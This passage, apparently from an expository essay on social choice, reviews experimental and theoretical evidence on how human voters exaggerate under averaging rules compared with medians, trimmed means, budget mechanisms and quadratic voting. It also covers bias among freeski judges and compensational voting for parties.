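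The reason is that a student can often misreport without changing the median. If everyone else votes sincerely, a student assigned 15 gets the same result with any of the eleven votes from 10 to 20. A student who understood this and picked one of the eleven at random would vote sincerely 9% of the time.

It also explains why practice didn't help. A student who votes for a more extreme number sees the result move under averaging, but under the median most students can't change the result whatever they vote, so they have no feedback to learn from. The share of sincere votes stayed between 17% and 23% throughout the experiment. In the three phases where students kept their numbers, about 50% to 60% of the votes were insincere but on the correct side of the previous result, as when a student with a 15 reports 18 after seeing a result of 10.

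Puppe and Rollmann found much the same with a version of the median adapted to budgets. Their rule takes the median request for each project and then scales the three medians so they add up to 100. For example, if the medians are 20, 50 and 20, the projects get 22.2, 55.6 and 22.2. Across all rounds, 19.0% of votes were sincere under this rule and 6.2% under the mean rule.

The scaling step sometimes lets participants gain by misreporting their preferences. With one set of peaks, a participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could get that split by asking for 35, 35 and 30, provided the other four voted sincerely. The low request for the third project lowers its median to 30, and scaling then doubles the three medians from 10, 10 and 30 to 20, 20 and 60. None of the participants in this position found this strategy. A rule can be manipulable in theory but hard to manipulate in practice. The mean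 rule is easier to manipulate because a participant only has to think of asking for more.

People were more honest when their own vote could decide the result. In each set of peaks, one participant could bring the result exactly to their own peak if the others voted sincerely. When these participants knew everyone's peaks, 41.7% of their votes were sincere, compared with 19.0% for the others. Some participants said in the questionnaire that they had misreported to irritate the rest of the group. Under the median, misreporting usually doesn't change the result if the vote stays on the same side of it as the participant's peak.

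Block's doctoral thesis *Single-Peaked Preferences* (2014) compared the mean and the median for decisions about a single number. According to Puppe and Rollmann, Block found that many people whose vote did not affect the median misreported their preference when doing so was harmless. Rollmann adds that the order in which participants used the rules affected how they voted under the median when they did not know each other's preferences. Habits from one rule may therefore carry over to another, which is a good reason to give each participant only one rule, as both later comparisons did.

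The effect of averaging is therefore better measured by the difference in insincere votes between the mean and the median than by the share under the mean alone. If 91% of votes are insincere under the mean and 80% are insincere under the median, we shouldn't attribute the whole 91% to the mean. The difference is about 11 percentage points in the experiment with numbers from 0 to 20, and about 13 points in the budget experiment.

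Counting sincere votes misses part of the effect, because someone with a peak of 60 counts as insincere whether they report 65 or 100. Puppe and Rollmann also measured how far votes were from participants' peaks and found that they were farther away under the mean rule. In De Sinopoli and colleagues' experiment, votes under the median were more spread out, although 0, 10 and 20 were still the most popular choices. Averaging seems to change both how often people misreport and what kind of misreport they make.

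For a consultation that asks people only once, the first-round difference in honesty between the rules matters more than the overall difference. In the first round without information about the others, at least 24% of votes were sincere under Puppe and Rollmann's median-based rule, compared with 21% under the mean rule. The true median-based figure is probably a few points higher, because the 24% leaves out honest votes by participants who could have gained from the scaling trick. Most of the difference appeared only after people had seen some results, and by the fifth round sincere votes were at least four times as common under the median-based rule as under the mean rule.

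### What exaggeration cost the groups

If everyone exaggerates perfectly, the group can still reach a reasonable compromise. Puppe and Rollmann chose their sets of peaks so that the predicted equilibrium result was the same under both rules. Any difference in earnings therefore had to come from how people actually voted.

Participants earned an average of 39.3 points (about 39 cents) per round under the median-based rule and 33.3 points (about 33 cents) under the mean rule. The advantage was larger when participants knew each other's peaks (43.4 points against 34.2) than when they did not (36.8 against 32.8). When participants knew the peaks, 89% of results under the median-based rule and 65% under the mean rule were efficient, meaning that no other split would have made someone better off without making someone else worse off.

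The difference in earnings depends heavily on how the researchers paid people. Participants lost much of their payment if the outcome was even slightly away from their peak, which favors any rule that tends to give one person exactly what they want. Groups reached the expected equilibrium, which was always somebody's peak, in 13.5% of rounds under the median-based rule and 2.8% under the mean rule. These additional exact matches could account for a good part of the gap in earnings.

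When the researchers instead measured the plain distance between the result and everyone's peaks, the median-based rule still did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). They also warn that the comparison depends on the peaks they chose. The experiment gives some reason to think that exaggeration under averaging makes groups worse off, but the 18% difference in earnings can't be assumed to hold for a real budget.

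In the experiment with numbers from 0 to 20, the average settled close to 10 by the end of each phase, while the median kept shifting. We can't infer much about honesty from this, because evenly spread numbers average 10 whether everyone is sincere or everyone exaggerates fully. Harmless misreports are a better explanation for the shifting median. A student with a 15 can report 20 without changing the median, but if the student whose vote should be the median also misreports, the result will jump to someone else's vote.

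### From economics students to the public

The participants in these experiments were unusually well prepared to exaggerate. In De Sinopoli and colleagues' averaging experiment, 86% were economics undergraduates. In the budget experiment, more than half were studying business engineering, compared with only 13.5% of students at the university, as Rollmann notes. The budget participants also had a calculator, read a worked example of the voting rule and answered questions to check their understanding. Few members of the public prepare like this for a survey, so beginners in the laboratory probably vote strategically more often than people in general would.

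Group size also limits the findings. No group in these experiments had more than 21 voters, and in a group of thousands, people would gain far less than six cents by exaggerating. The students exaggerated for a few cents, which suggests that people will misreport for a small gain if they see no harm in it, but doesn't show what they do when they see some harm.

Each version of the experiment with numbers from 0 to 20 also had only four independent groups, and the 21 members of each group reacted to the same results. The statistical tests compared individual students, so they overstate how certain the differences are. Puppe and Rollmann had 12 groups for each rule and based their tests on groups, which makes their comparison more reliable.

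The wording of the instructions seems to be a smaller problem. De Sinopoli and colleagues avoided any mention of voting or parties because earlier research had found that people behave differently when an experiment is presented as an election. But sincere votes were also rare in the budget experiment, where the instructions told participants that they were taking part in an election to fund three projects. So the exaggeration doesn't seem to depend on students thinking they were playing a number game.

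The harder problem is that the preferences were assigned. People with real convictions might exaggerate less, because they would feel dishonest, or more, because they care about the outcome, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger. In Puppe and Rollmann's campus vote, where the preferences were real and nobody had practice rounds, the voting rule had no detectable effect on how extreme the votes were.

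## Medians, trimmed means and limited vote budgets

People exaggerate under the mean rule because each extra point they ask for moves the result. A group can reduce this incentive by using the median, by trimming the most extreme reports before averaging, or by giving everyone a limited number of votes, so that a strong answer on one question leaves fewer votes for the others. Only the median removes the incentive entirely, and it can do so only because it ignores how far anyone's preference lies beyond the result.

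### The median and its price

As the thermostat example showed, a voter who switches from a sincere report to a false one can move the median only away from their own peak. Someone whose peak is above the median can only lower it, and someone whose peak is below it can only raise it. This holds whatever the other voters report. Voters with peaks above the median can't raise it by exaggerating together, and those with peaks below it don't want to help them.

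The guarantee needs an odd number of voters. If two people have peaks of 40 and 60 and the group averages the middle two reports, it is using the mean rule. An even-sized group can avoid this by always taking the lower of the middle two.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask people only for their peak, treat everyone alike and never choose a result that everyone would agree to change. He proved that if preferences are single-peaked, every strategy-proof rule of this kind takes the median of people's reports and some fixed ballots that the organizer adds in advance. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters.

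LeGrand and Cytron, in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, show a drawback of the plain median. If five people report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4. With the median, the two people who reported 1 get nothing they wanted. The median would still be 0 if they had reported 0.1, or if the three people at 0 barely cared and the other two cared a great deal.

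No strategy-proof rule can avoid all of this insensitivity. Suppose a rule gives 50 when someone reports 70 and 55 when they report 100. A person with a peak of 70 would report 100 to bring the result closer to 70. To be strategy-proof, the rule has to treat the two reports alike, even when they come from people who sincerely want different outcomes. Border and Jordan, in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call such rules "uncompromising", because voters can't gain influence by taking an extreme position.

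Fixed ballots can still protect minorities. If the organizer adds ballots at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to the five reports above, the median of all nine numbers is 0.4, the same as the mean. These evenly spaced points also predict the result of strategic averaging. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, proved that when a group divides money between two projects, this is the only strategy-proof and *proportional* rule among those that treat voters alike and whose results don't jump when a report changes slightly. Proportional means that if every voter wants to give all the money to one project or the other, each project's share of the money equals its share of supporters.

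LeGrand and Cytron reached the same rule by imagining software that exaggerates on everyone's behalf. People enter their sincere ratings, and the program calculates what they would report if they all kept adjusting their answers until nobody wanted to change. Five critics rated the film *Videodrome* 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88, which gives a mean of 0.716 and a median of 0.8. The program changes these ratings to 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 and publishes their mean, 0.7. If the program can use numbers from −99 to 100 instead, the result is 0.8, the same as the median. The organizer can therefore choose how much weight to give the majority without rewarding anyone for exaggerating.

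This is hard to explain to the critics. A published score of 0.7 is neither the average nor the middle rating, and a critic who doesn't follow the reasoning may exaggerate anyway. Most participants in earlier experiments misreported even under the plain median, which is much easier to understand.

### Why a shared budget is harder

With three or more projects, taking a separate median for each one usually gives amounts that don't add up. Freeman and colleagues give an example with three voters:

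| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Voter B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Voter C | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Separate medians | 50% | 50% | 10% | 110% |

Scaling the medians down so that they add up to 100% would let some voters gain by misreporting their preferences, as under the rule Puppe and Rollmann tested in the laboratory.

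Moulin expected the extension to two dimensions to be difficult, and Border and Jordan showed one reason why. If how much a person wants of one thing depends on how much they get of another, the only strategy-proof rule can be dictatorship, where one voter decides everything. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar theorem by Zhou that covers a very wide range of preferences. To get any further, researchers have to assume more about what people want. Most assume that voters care only about the differences between the actual budget and their ideal one, added up across all projects. A euro too much for parks is then as bad as a euro too little for schools.

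On that assumption, Freeman and colleagues found a way to make the medians add up to 100%. Their rule gives every project extra ballots, one more than the number of voters. These all start at 0, where the medians are also 0, and rise together until the medians total 100%. The researchers call such rules *moving-phantom mechanisms*, the phantoms being the extra ballots. In one version, called independent markets, the extra ballots stay evenly spaced as they rise. For voters A, B and C, they stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60, and the projects get 40%, 40% and 20%.

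Voter A is now 80 percentage points from their ideal budget, adding up the differences across the three projects. Suppose A exaggerates in the way that works under the mean rule and asks for everything to go to project 3. If the ballots did not move, project 3 would still get 20%, while project 2, which A also likes, would fall from 40% to 20%. The total would be only 80%, so the ballots have to rise further. They stop when the projects get 50%, 25% and 25%, which is 100 points from A's ideal, 20 points further than if A had not exaggerated.

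The general proof follows the same steps. With the ballots held fixed, a false report either leaves a project's median unchanged or moves it away from what the voter wants. Moving the ballots afterward may help the voter, but never by more than the false report has already hurt them.

A strategy-proof and proportional rule can still choose a budget that every voter likes less than some alternative. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, one voter wants a split of 80, 20 and 0 and another wants 80, 0 and 20. Although both want 80% for the first project, independent markets gives it only 60% and gives the others 20% each. A split of 80, 10 and 10 would be closer to both voters' ideals. Another moving-phantom rule avoids this problem by minimizing the total distance from everyone's ideal budget, but it heavily favors majorities. If 100 people want all the money for one project and 99 want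 it all for another, the first project gets everything.

Brandt and colleagues proved that, with more than two projects and the usual assumption about distance, no rule can be strategy-proof, proportional and free of such waste. Freeman and colleagues had asked whether quite different strategy-proof rules exist. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents some, but shows that they can't offer better worst-case guarantees of fairness.

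More recently, researchers have therefore looked for rules that lose as little voter satisfaction as possible. Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, measure a voter's satisfaction by how much of the budget goes where that voter wants it. They show that any proportional rule will sometimes produce only two-thirds of the total satisfaction that the best possible split would when there are four projects, and only half when there are nine. Their new rule, UtilProp, never does worse than these limits, and in every case satisfies voters at least as well as any other known rule that is both strategy-proof and proportional. They also show that no strategy-proof rule that treats all projects alike can guarantee a stricter kind of fairness, in which each voter controls an equal share of the money and spends it only on projects that don't already have more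 than that voter wants.

All of this depends on whether people judge budgets by total distance from their ideal. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets*, tested this in 82 polls in Israel. Participants gave their ideal budget and then chose between pairs of budgets that differed from it. For example, someone whose ideal was 50, 30 and 20 might choose between 41, 30, 29 and 43, 40, 17. The first is closer in total distance, but someone who especially dislikes large cuts to any one area might choose the second. After dropping people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,778 sets of responses.

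None of the five formulas tested, including total distance, consistently predicted most people's choices. The usual assumption requires people to treat increases and cuts alike and to treat all budget areas alike, but fewer than 10% of participants came close to doing both. Almost 90% answered consistently with a much weaker assumption, that moving a budget straight toward someone's ideal makes it better for them.

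This supports using the median on a single scale, which needs only single-peaked preferences, but it weakens the case for the budget rules, because people who judge budgets differently may be able to gain by misreporting. Suppose the voter who wanted 80, 20 and 0 cares most about whichever project falls furthest short of its ideal amount, as a proportion of that amount. Under independent markets, they can report 82, 18 and 0 and get 62, 18 and 20 instead of 60, 20 and 20. Their worst-off project then has 77.5% of its ideal amount instead of 75%. But the voter would need to know the other reports and calculate carefully to shift two percentage points of the budget. The budget rules probably still discourage crude exaggeration, even if "strategy-proof" is too strong a term for them.

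### Dropping the highest and lowest answers

A *trimmed mean* is the average of the reports left after dropping an equal number of the highest and the lowest. Figure skating and ski jumping use it for judges' scores, and LIBOR, once the main benchmark for interest rates between banks, used it too. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) reports that an international body of securities regulators recommended trimming on the grounds that it reduces the incentive to manipulate. This seems plausible, since trimming removes an absurdly high score.

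A report that is dropped can still affect the result by keeping another report in. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives an example with five people whose peaks are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If everyone is sincere and the group drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, the result is 0.35. The person with a peak of 0.65 wants a higher result. If they report 1, their report is dropped instead of the 0.85, and the result rises to about 0.42. The person with a peak of 0.85 then has a reason to report 1 as well, which raises the result to about 0.47. The three people with low peaks can respond by reporting values below their peaks.

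Louis and colleagues proved that exaggeration continues until everyone with a peak above the result reports 1 and everyone with a peak below it reports 0. If no two people share a peak, at most one person reports anything in between. This holds for any amount of trimming that leaves more than the middle report. The table applies this to the five people in the example.

| Rule | Result if all are sincere | Result if all are strategic | Average distance from people's peaks (strategic) | Largest distance (strategic) |
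|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Highest and lowest dropped | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The proof uses a stricter definition of equilibrium than the one used for the mean rule. If all five people report 0.9, nobody can change the trimmed mean alone, because trimming removes a single different report. That makes 0.9 a Nash equilibrium even if all five dislike the result. Louis and colleagues therefore look for a *strong equilibrium*, in which no group of people can all gain by changing their reports together.

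As with the mean rule, a shortcut gives the result: take the median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed points. If the group drops d reports at each end, the fixed points are

(j − d) / (n − 2d), for j = 1, 2, …, n − 1,

counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. For five people, the points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with no trimming, and 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 when one report drops out at each end. Under the median, two are at 0 and two are at 1. Trimming pushes the fixed points toward the ends, so they do less to hold the result near the center of the scale. The result moves toward the median voter's peak instead.

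Among strategic voters, trimming therefore changes who wins more than how people vote. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), the published version of the study, found that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. The last two columns of the table show the same pattern.

Trimming can also hurt sincere minorities, because the organizer can't tell sincere extreme reports from exaggerated ones and trimming removes both. Suppose 30% of a large group truly want 1 and the rest want 0. The mean is 0.3, but after dropping the top and bottom tenth of the reports it is 0.25. If only 10% want 1, trimming removes all of their reports and the result is 0.

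### What students did when extreme votes dropped out

Louis and colleagues tested their predictions on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. Throughout the experiment, 45 students voted under the mean, 45 under a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest votes, and 45 under the median. They voted in groups of five for 80 rounds (76 in one session because of a technical problem), with new groups and new peaks each round. Peaks and votes ran from 1 to 100, and a student's score was 100 minus the distance between the result and their peak. In a round that counted toward payment, moving the result ten points closer to their peak earned a student about 12 cents.

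The conditions strongly favored strategic voting. Students saw everyone's peaks and watched the others' votes change in real time, while the software showed what each student would earn. They had at least 20 seconds to adjust their votes, and voting ended at a random moment up to five seconds later.

| Average distance, in points | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the result to the median voter's peak | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
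| From the result to the center of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |
| From a student's vote to their own peak | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the student with the middle peak | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| The same, for the students on either side of the middle | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| The same, for the students with the highest and lowest peaks | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

Dropping two of the five votes reduced the average exaggeration by less than a point, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under both the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at the ends of the scale. The results moved toward the median voter's peak and away from the center, as predicted.

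Trimming had a small effect on the students with the highest and lowest peaks, who voted about two points closer to their true preference than under the mean. This makes sense because trimming removes the highest vote, so whoever cast it gains nothing by raising it further. Under the median, the same students misreported as much as they did under the mean, probably because their votes rarely affected the result. The student with the middle peak, whose vote usually did affect the result, was almost completely sincere.

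The differences between the results are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary group, because the researchers chose sets of peaks for which the rules should give different answers and left out many for which they should agree. That was a sensible way to test the theory, but a committee whose median member is near the center of the scale might get nearly the same result whichever rule it uses.

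### Judges who score their compatriots

Krumer and colleagues studied what happened when judging panels in freeski halfpipe switched to trimming. In this Olympic event, skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, a skier's score was the average of five judges' scores. From then on, panels had six judges, or occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores.

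The researchers had 29,383 scores from 55 judges between 2013 and 2024. They compared judges from the skier's own country with the other judges who had watched the same run, because they couldn't observe what a judge really thought of it. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did, after allowing for how strict each judge was that season. After the change, the gap was 0.125 points and no longer statistically significant.

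Judges also became less likely to give a compatriot the top score on the panel. In men's events, they did so 28.1% of the time before the change, compared with 20% expected by chance on a panel of five, and 19.4% of the time afterward, close to the 16.7% expected on a panel of six. In women's events, the share fell from 27.9% to 21.2%, which was still significantly above chance.

The evidence that trimming reduced the bias is weaker than the number of scores suggests, because only 2,650 of them came from judges scoring compatriots. The bias was significant before the change and insignificant after it, but the drop itself was not significant. It was estimated at 0.240 points with a standard error of 0.168, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 0.6 points to a slight rise. The bias fell by a large and significant amount in men's finals but barely changed in women's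 finals, going from 0.477 to 0.468.

Other things changed around the same time. Adding a sixth judge could by itself shrink the measured bias, but the researchers calculate that it would do so by at most 20%, and they found a fall of 66%. After the 2019/20 season, head judges also got an automatic alert when scores were too far apart. The spread of scores for the same run didn't narrow, which counts against the alert as an explanation. Only 12 of the 55 judges worked in both periods. Snowboard halfpipe has used trimming all along, so comparing these judges with halfpipe judges over the same years might help separate the effect of trimming from other changes.

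Trimming doesn't guarantee impartial judges. Krumer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found national bias in ski jumping and figure skating, both of which trim scores. Relative to the usual disagreement between judges, the bias in figure skating was larger than the bias in freeski before trimming.

The judges and the Cypriot students faced different incentives, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Each group of students included some who wanted a higher result and some who wanted a lower one, and one student's extreme vote could keep an ally's vote in the count. A judge with a compatriot in the competition is usually the only one on the panel with a reason to favor that skier. Suppose five judges give a run 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90, and the sixth, a compatriot, thinks it deserves 88. Without trimming, a score of 100 from the sixth judge would raise the result from 88 to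 90. With trimming, any score of 90 or more would raise it only to 88.5, so the judge gains nothing by going above the highest score from the others.

Judges also have something to lose. Their names and scores are public, the official results now mark the trimmed scores, and a judge whose scores often differ from the rest of the panel's may not get future work. The students risked nothing by voting 100. This may be why the judges' bias was less than half a point even without trimming, while the students' votes were about 20 points from their peaks. If trimming does make judges fairer, it may be because it reduces the already small reward for bias until it isn't worth the embarrassment.

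An anonymous public consultation is more like the laboratory than the judging panel in that it has people on both sides of the issue, and nobody's reputation suffers from an extreme answer. Trimming could still stop one or two people from distorting the result in a small group, but it is much less likely to make a divided public more sincere.

### A limited supply of votes

Medians and trimming change how an extreme answer is counted, while a vote budget makes people use more of a limited supply of credits to give one. In *quadratic voting*, everyone gets the same number of credits to spend on several proposals, and casting k votes on a proposal takes k² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. The organizer then adds up the votes for and against each proposal. According to *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020), the argument for this system is that voters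 will reveal how strongly they feel by spending more credits per vote on the issues they care about most.

The squared cost matters because a strategic voter would often spend everything on one issue if every vote cost one credit. Suppose a resident has 125 credits and cares twice as much about a new park as about parking charges, and each vote is equally likely to change either decision. At one credit per vote, the resident should put all 125 on the park, because every vote there is worth twice as much. Under quadratic voting, the best choice is ten votes on the park and five on parking, which cost 100 and 25 credits and match the two-to-one ratio of the resident's concerns. An eleventh vote on the park would cost another 21 credits, so the resident would have to give up three of the five votes on parking.

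That result depends on the resident thinking that an extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome on either issue. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites a proof by Lalley and Weyl that quadratic costs lead to the best overall result when everyone agrees on that chance. If the park is certain to win, the resident should move credits to parking, even though parking matters less to them. Their votes would then reflect both how much they care about each issue and how close they expect each decision to be.

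A fixed budget also can't show how much one person cares compared with another. Someone who is passionate about every proposal has the same number of credits as someone mildly interested in all of them. If there is only one proposal and the credits have no other use, both will spend all their credits on it. With 100 credits each, they will cast ten votes for or against, just as strategic voters under the mean rule report 0 or 100.

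The same thing happens when people choose a level instead of voting yes or no. Suppose votes push a budget up or down from its current level of 40. Someone who wants 60 and someone who wants 100 both have reason to push it up, and until it reaches 60, the number of credits that votes require gives the first person no reason to push less hard. Both hold back to the extent that they value using the credits for something else.

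Freeman and colleagues describe a simpler vote budget in which exaggeration does no harm to the result. Each voter gets one credit for each project and can spend any part of it on that project, but can't move it to another. The group then divides the money in proportion to the credits spent. For voters A, B and C from the earlier example, the equilibrium looks like this:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
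|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total credits | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the budget | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Everyone spends a full credit on projects that get less than they want and nothing on projects that get more. No vote resembles anyone's ideal budget, but the result is the same as under the independent markets mechanism, where people are asked for their ideals and have no reason to lie. An organizer who needs only a decision could use either system, but one who also wants to know what people think should ask for their ideals.

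Surveys can show whether people like having a vote budget, which is a separate question from whether it makes them more sincere. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents tried both ranking projects and cumulative voting, in which they spread a fixed number of points among projects with no penalty for concentrating them. Cumulative voting was preferred by 75% and ranking by 19%. On a scale from one to ten, respondents rated how well each method let them express their preferences at 7.6 for cumulative voting and 6.1 for ranking. Yet when asked in general terms, they leaned toward a simple method over a more accurate but complicated one. That could be a problem for quadratic voting, which also requires people to understand squares.

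Comparing quadratic votes with answers on an ordinary rating scale can't by itself show whether people have become more sincere, because the vote budget would make extreme answers rarer even if people were trying to exaggerate just as much. On a rating scale, someone can mark all ten of a survey's questions "extremely important". With 100 credits, they can cast ten votes on one question and none on the others, or about three on each. To test for sincerity, an experiment would need a separate measure of what people want, such as assigned preferences or a later choice that costs them real money.

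Quadratic voting works better against the habit of calling everything extremely important than against strategic exaggeration. People who would tick the end of every scale have to decide which issues matter most to them, so their votes show priorities that their ratings would not. Strategic voters also have to choose, but they can still misstate their priorities by putting extra votes on a close decision and fewer on one that seems safe.

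## Evidence from real decisions

In the laboratory experiments, participants preferred a particular number only because they were paid to. In studies of real decisions, people have their own preferences, but researchers know less about what those preferences are. These studies mostly found less exaggeration than the laboratory experiments did, but only one compared averaging with taking the median.

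### A campus vote over real money

In that study, *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022), Puppe and Rollmann asked 30 groups of 17 students to split 100 euros per group between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. They drew the 510 students at random from the people registered for laboratory experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In July 2017 they emailed the groups, explaining the mean or the median rule in a sentence or two and inviting each student to make an "individual proposal" for the split. Voting took about five minutes and students were not paid for it, but the donations were real. In total, the workshop received 2,031.60 euros and the garden 968.40.

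The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the rule affects turnout. They also predicted that votes would vary more under the mean rule, because nearly everyone votes for 0 or 100 in its equilibrium. Seventy-four students voted under the mean rule and 66 under the median rule. The variance of their votes did not differ significantly (p = 0.553, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time), and neither did the overall distribution of votes (p = 0.830). The most common vote was to give the workshop everything, and many others were close to a 70–30 split in one direction or the other.

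The students' own expectations make this more surprising. On average, they expected about nine people in their group to vote and the workshop to get about 62 euros. If the other eight averaged 62, anyone who wanted the workshop to get more than about 66 euros should have voted for 100, and anyone who wanted it to get less than 55 should have voted for 0. Rollmann counted only 12 such votes out of 74, and nine of them came from students who said they really wanted one project to get everything. None of the 15 groups under the mean rule reached an equilibrium.

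In the questionnaire, five of the 74 students admitted that they had not voted for the split they preferred. Four had moved their vote in the direction that would help them. One wanted the workshop to get 60 euros and voted for 80, and another wanted an even split and voted for 0. Both expected the result to match their preferred split exactly, so by their own estimates they had exaggerated by the right amount. The other two wanted 80 and 85, expected much lower results and voted for 100. So some people can work out the strategy for themselves from a short email.

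Under the median rule, six of the 66 students admitted misreporting, a slightly higher share than under the mean rule (9% against 7%). Five of the six had moved their vote further away from the result they expected, as they would have under the mean rule. In seven of the 15 median groups, exaggerating could change the result because an even number of people voted and the middle two votes were averaged. In two of those groups, one of the middle voters had exaggerated. The students couldn't know in advance whether the number of voters would be odd or even, so the median groups also had some reason to exaggerate, which makes a difference between the rules harder to find.

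By the researchers' classification, 81% of students voting under the mean rule overestimated how far their own vote had moved the result. Rollmann found that students who thought they had a lot of influence did not cast more extreme votes. Men voted more extremely than women, with about 26% of men and 9% of women voting within one euro of an end of the scale. Men were also more likely to vote strategically in the laboratory, but the gap among these students could reflect stronger opinions or a greater liking for round numbers.

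### What the campus vote could have missed

With 74 votes in one group and 66 in the other, the usual test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in variance only if one variance is about twice the other. Suppose that sincere votes would have averaged 65 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. If everyone under the mean rule had exaggerated fully, the variance would have more than tripled, and the test would almost certainly have detected the increase. If one voter in four had done so, roughly the rate among beginners in the laboratory, the variance would have risen by about two-thirds, and the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

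The comparison between the rules therefore shows that exaggeration was not widespread, but a minority may still have voted strategically. The number of votes at the ends of the scale is more informative. Only 16% of voters under the mean rule chose an end, so no more than that could have exaggerated fully, even if all nine students who claimed to want everything for one project were bluffing. Allowing for the size of the sample, the true rate could be from about 10% to 26%. The laboratory figure of a quarter is just inside this range, but the range assumes that nobody sincerely wanted to give one project everything, which is unlikely. The count also leaves out partial exaggeration, such as the vote of 80 from the student who wanted 60.

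If those nine students were honest, about one voter in eight had no room to exaggerate under the mean rule, which reduces the difference that an experiment like this can detect.

The students who voted may also have been unusually sincere. Nearly three-quarters of those invited didn't vote, and someone who cares only about influencing the result might well decide that a few euros for a bicycle workshop aren't worth five minutes. Rollmann suggests that people may vote out of civic duty, however much influence they think they have. Such people may also feel they ought to vote honestly. Random assignment makes the two halves of the experiment comparable, but it doesn't make either half typical of the people invited.

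### Voting for a party more extreme than oneself

In many countries no party governs alone, so policy is a compromise among several. A voter who cares about the policy then has a similar incentive to a committee member whose proposal will be averaged with others. If the voter wants a moderately left policy, supporting a party further to the left may be the best way to get it. Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, calls this *compensational voting*, because the voter is compensating for how later bargaining will dilute the party's programme.

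Kedar's model treats policy as the average of all the parties' positions, weighted by how much power each party has. Voters judge a party partly by its distance from their own position and partly by whether it pulls policy towards them. To judge the pull, they imagine what policy would be if the party did not exist and the others kept their relative strength. Leaving out the terms for background characteristics and for how much issues matter overall, a voter's support for a party is:

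−β × (v − p)² + (1 − β) × [(v − P₀)² − (v − P)²]

Here v is the voter's position, p is the party's position, P is the expected policy and P₀ is what policy would be without the party. If β is 1, voters care only about how close the party is to them. If β is 0, they care only about its effect on policy.

For example, suppose a left party is at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, a moderate-left party at 40 and a right-wing party at 80. The left party has 20% of the power and the other two have 40% each, so policy is at 50. A voter at 26 is slightly closer to the moderate-left party (14 points away) than to the left party (16 points away). But policy would be at 60 without the left party and at about 57 without the moderate-left party, so the left party moves policy further towards this voter. The voter prefers the left party if β is below 0.78 and the moderate-left party if β is higher.

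If voters care only about policy, the model also gives the position that a voter would like a party to take. This is the voter's position minus the weighted sum of the other parties' positions, all divided by the party's weight. When all parties have equal weight, this is the formula for the best report under the mean rule. The less weight a party has, the more extreme the voter wants it to be.

Kedar estimated β from election surveys in four countries. Respondents said which party they voted for and placed themselves and the parties on a left–right scale, or, in Britain, on seven separate issues. Kedar expected β to be lower in Norway and the Netherlands, where parties have to share power, than in Britain and Canada, where one party usually governs alone. The table gives the estimates for three ways of measuring each party's power.

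| Measure of a party's power | Netherlands, 1998 | Norway, 1989 | Canada, 1997 | Britain, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seats | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Share of votes | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Seats and cabinet posts combined | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The Netherlands fits the prediction well. Norway fits it less well, because its estimates often overlap statistically with those for Britain and Canada, and its estimate on the vote-share measure is slightly higher than Canada's. In all 12 cases, Kedar could reject the simpler model in which voters care only about how close a party is to them. β is a weight on two quantities of different sizes, so these results don't show how many people vote compensationally.

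The results also depend on how the parties' positions are measured. Kedar used each respondent's own placement of the parties, reasoning that people vote according to what they believe. When the analysis used the average placement instead, the differences between the countries no longer followed any pattern. With only four countries, something other than power-sharing could also explain the differences that do appear.

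A rival explanation is the directional theory of voting, developed by Macdonald, Listhaug and Rabinowitz. In this theory, voters want a party that is on their side of an issue and feels strongly about it, whatever happens in later negotiations. This can explain why moderate people vote for parties more extreme than themselves without assuming that they vote strategically. *Relative Extremism and Relative Moderation* adds that the theory is about emotional intensity. Researchers have often used extreme positions as a stand-in for intensity, but the two need not go together.

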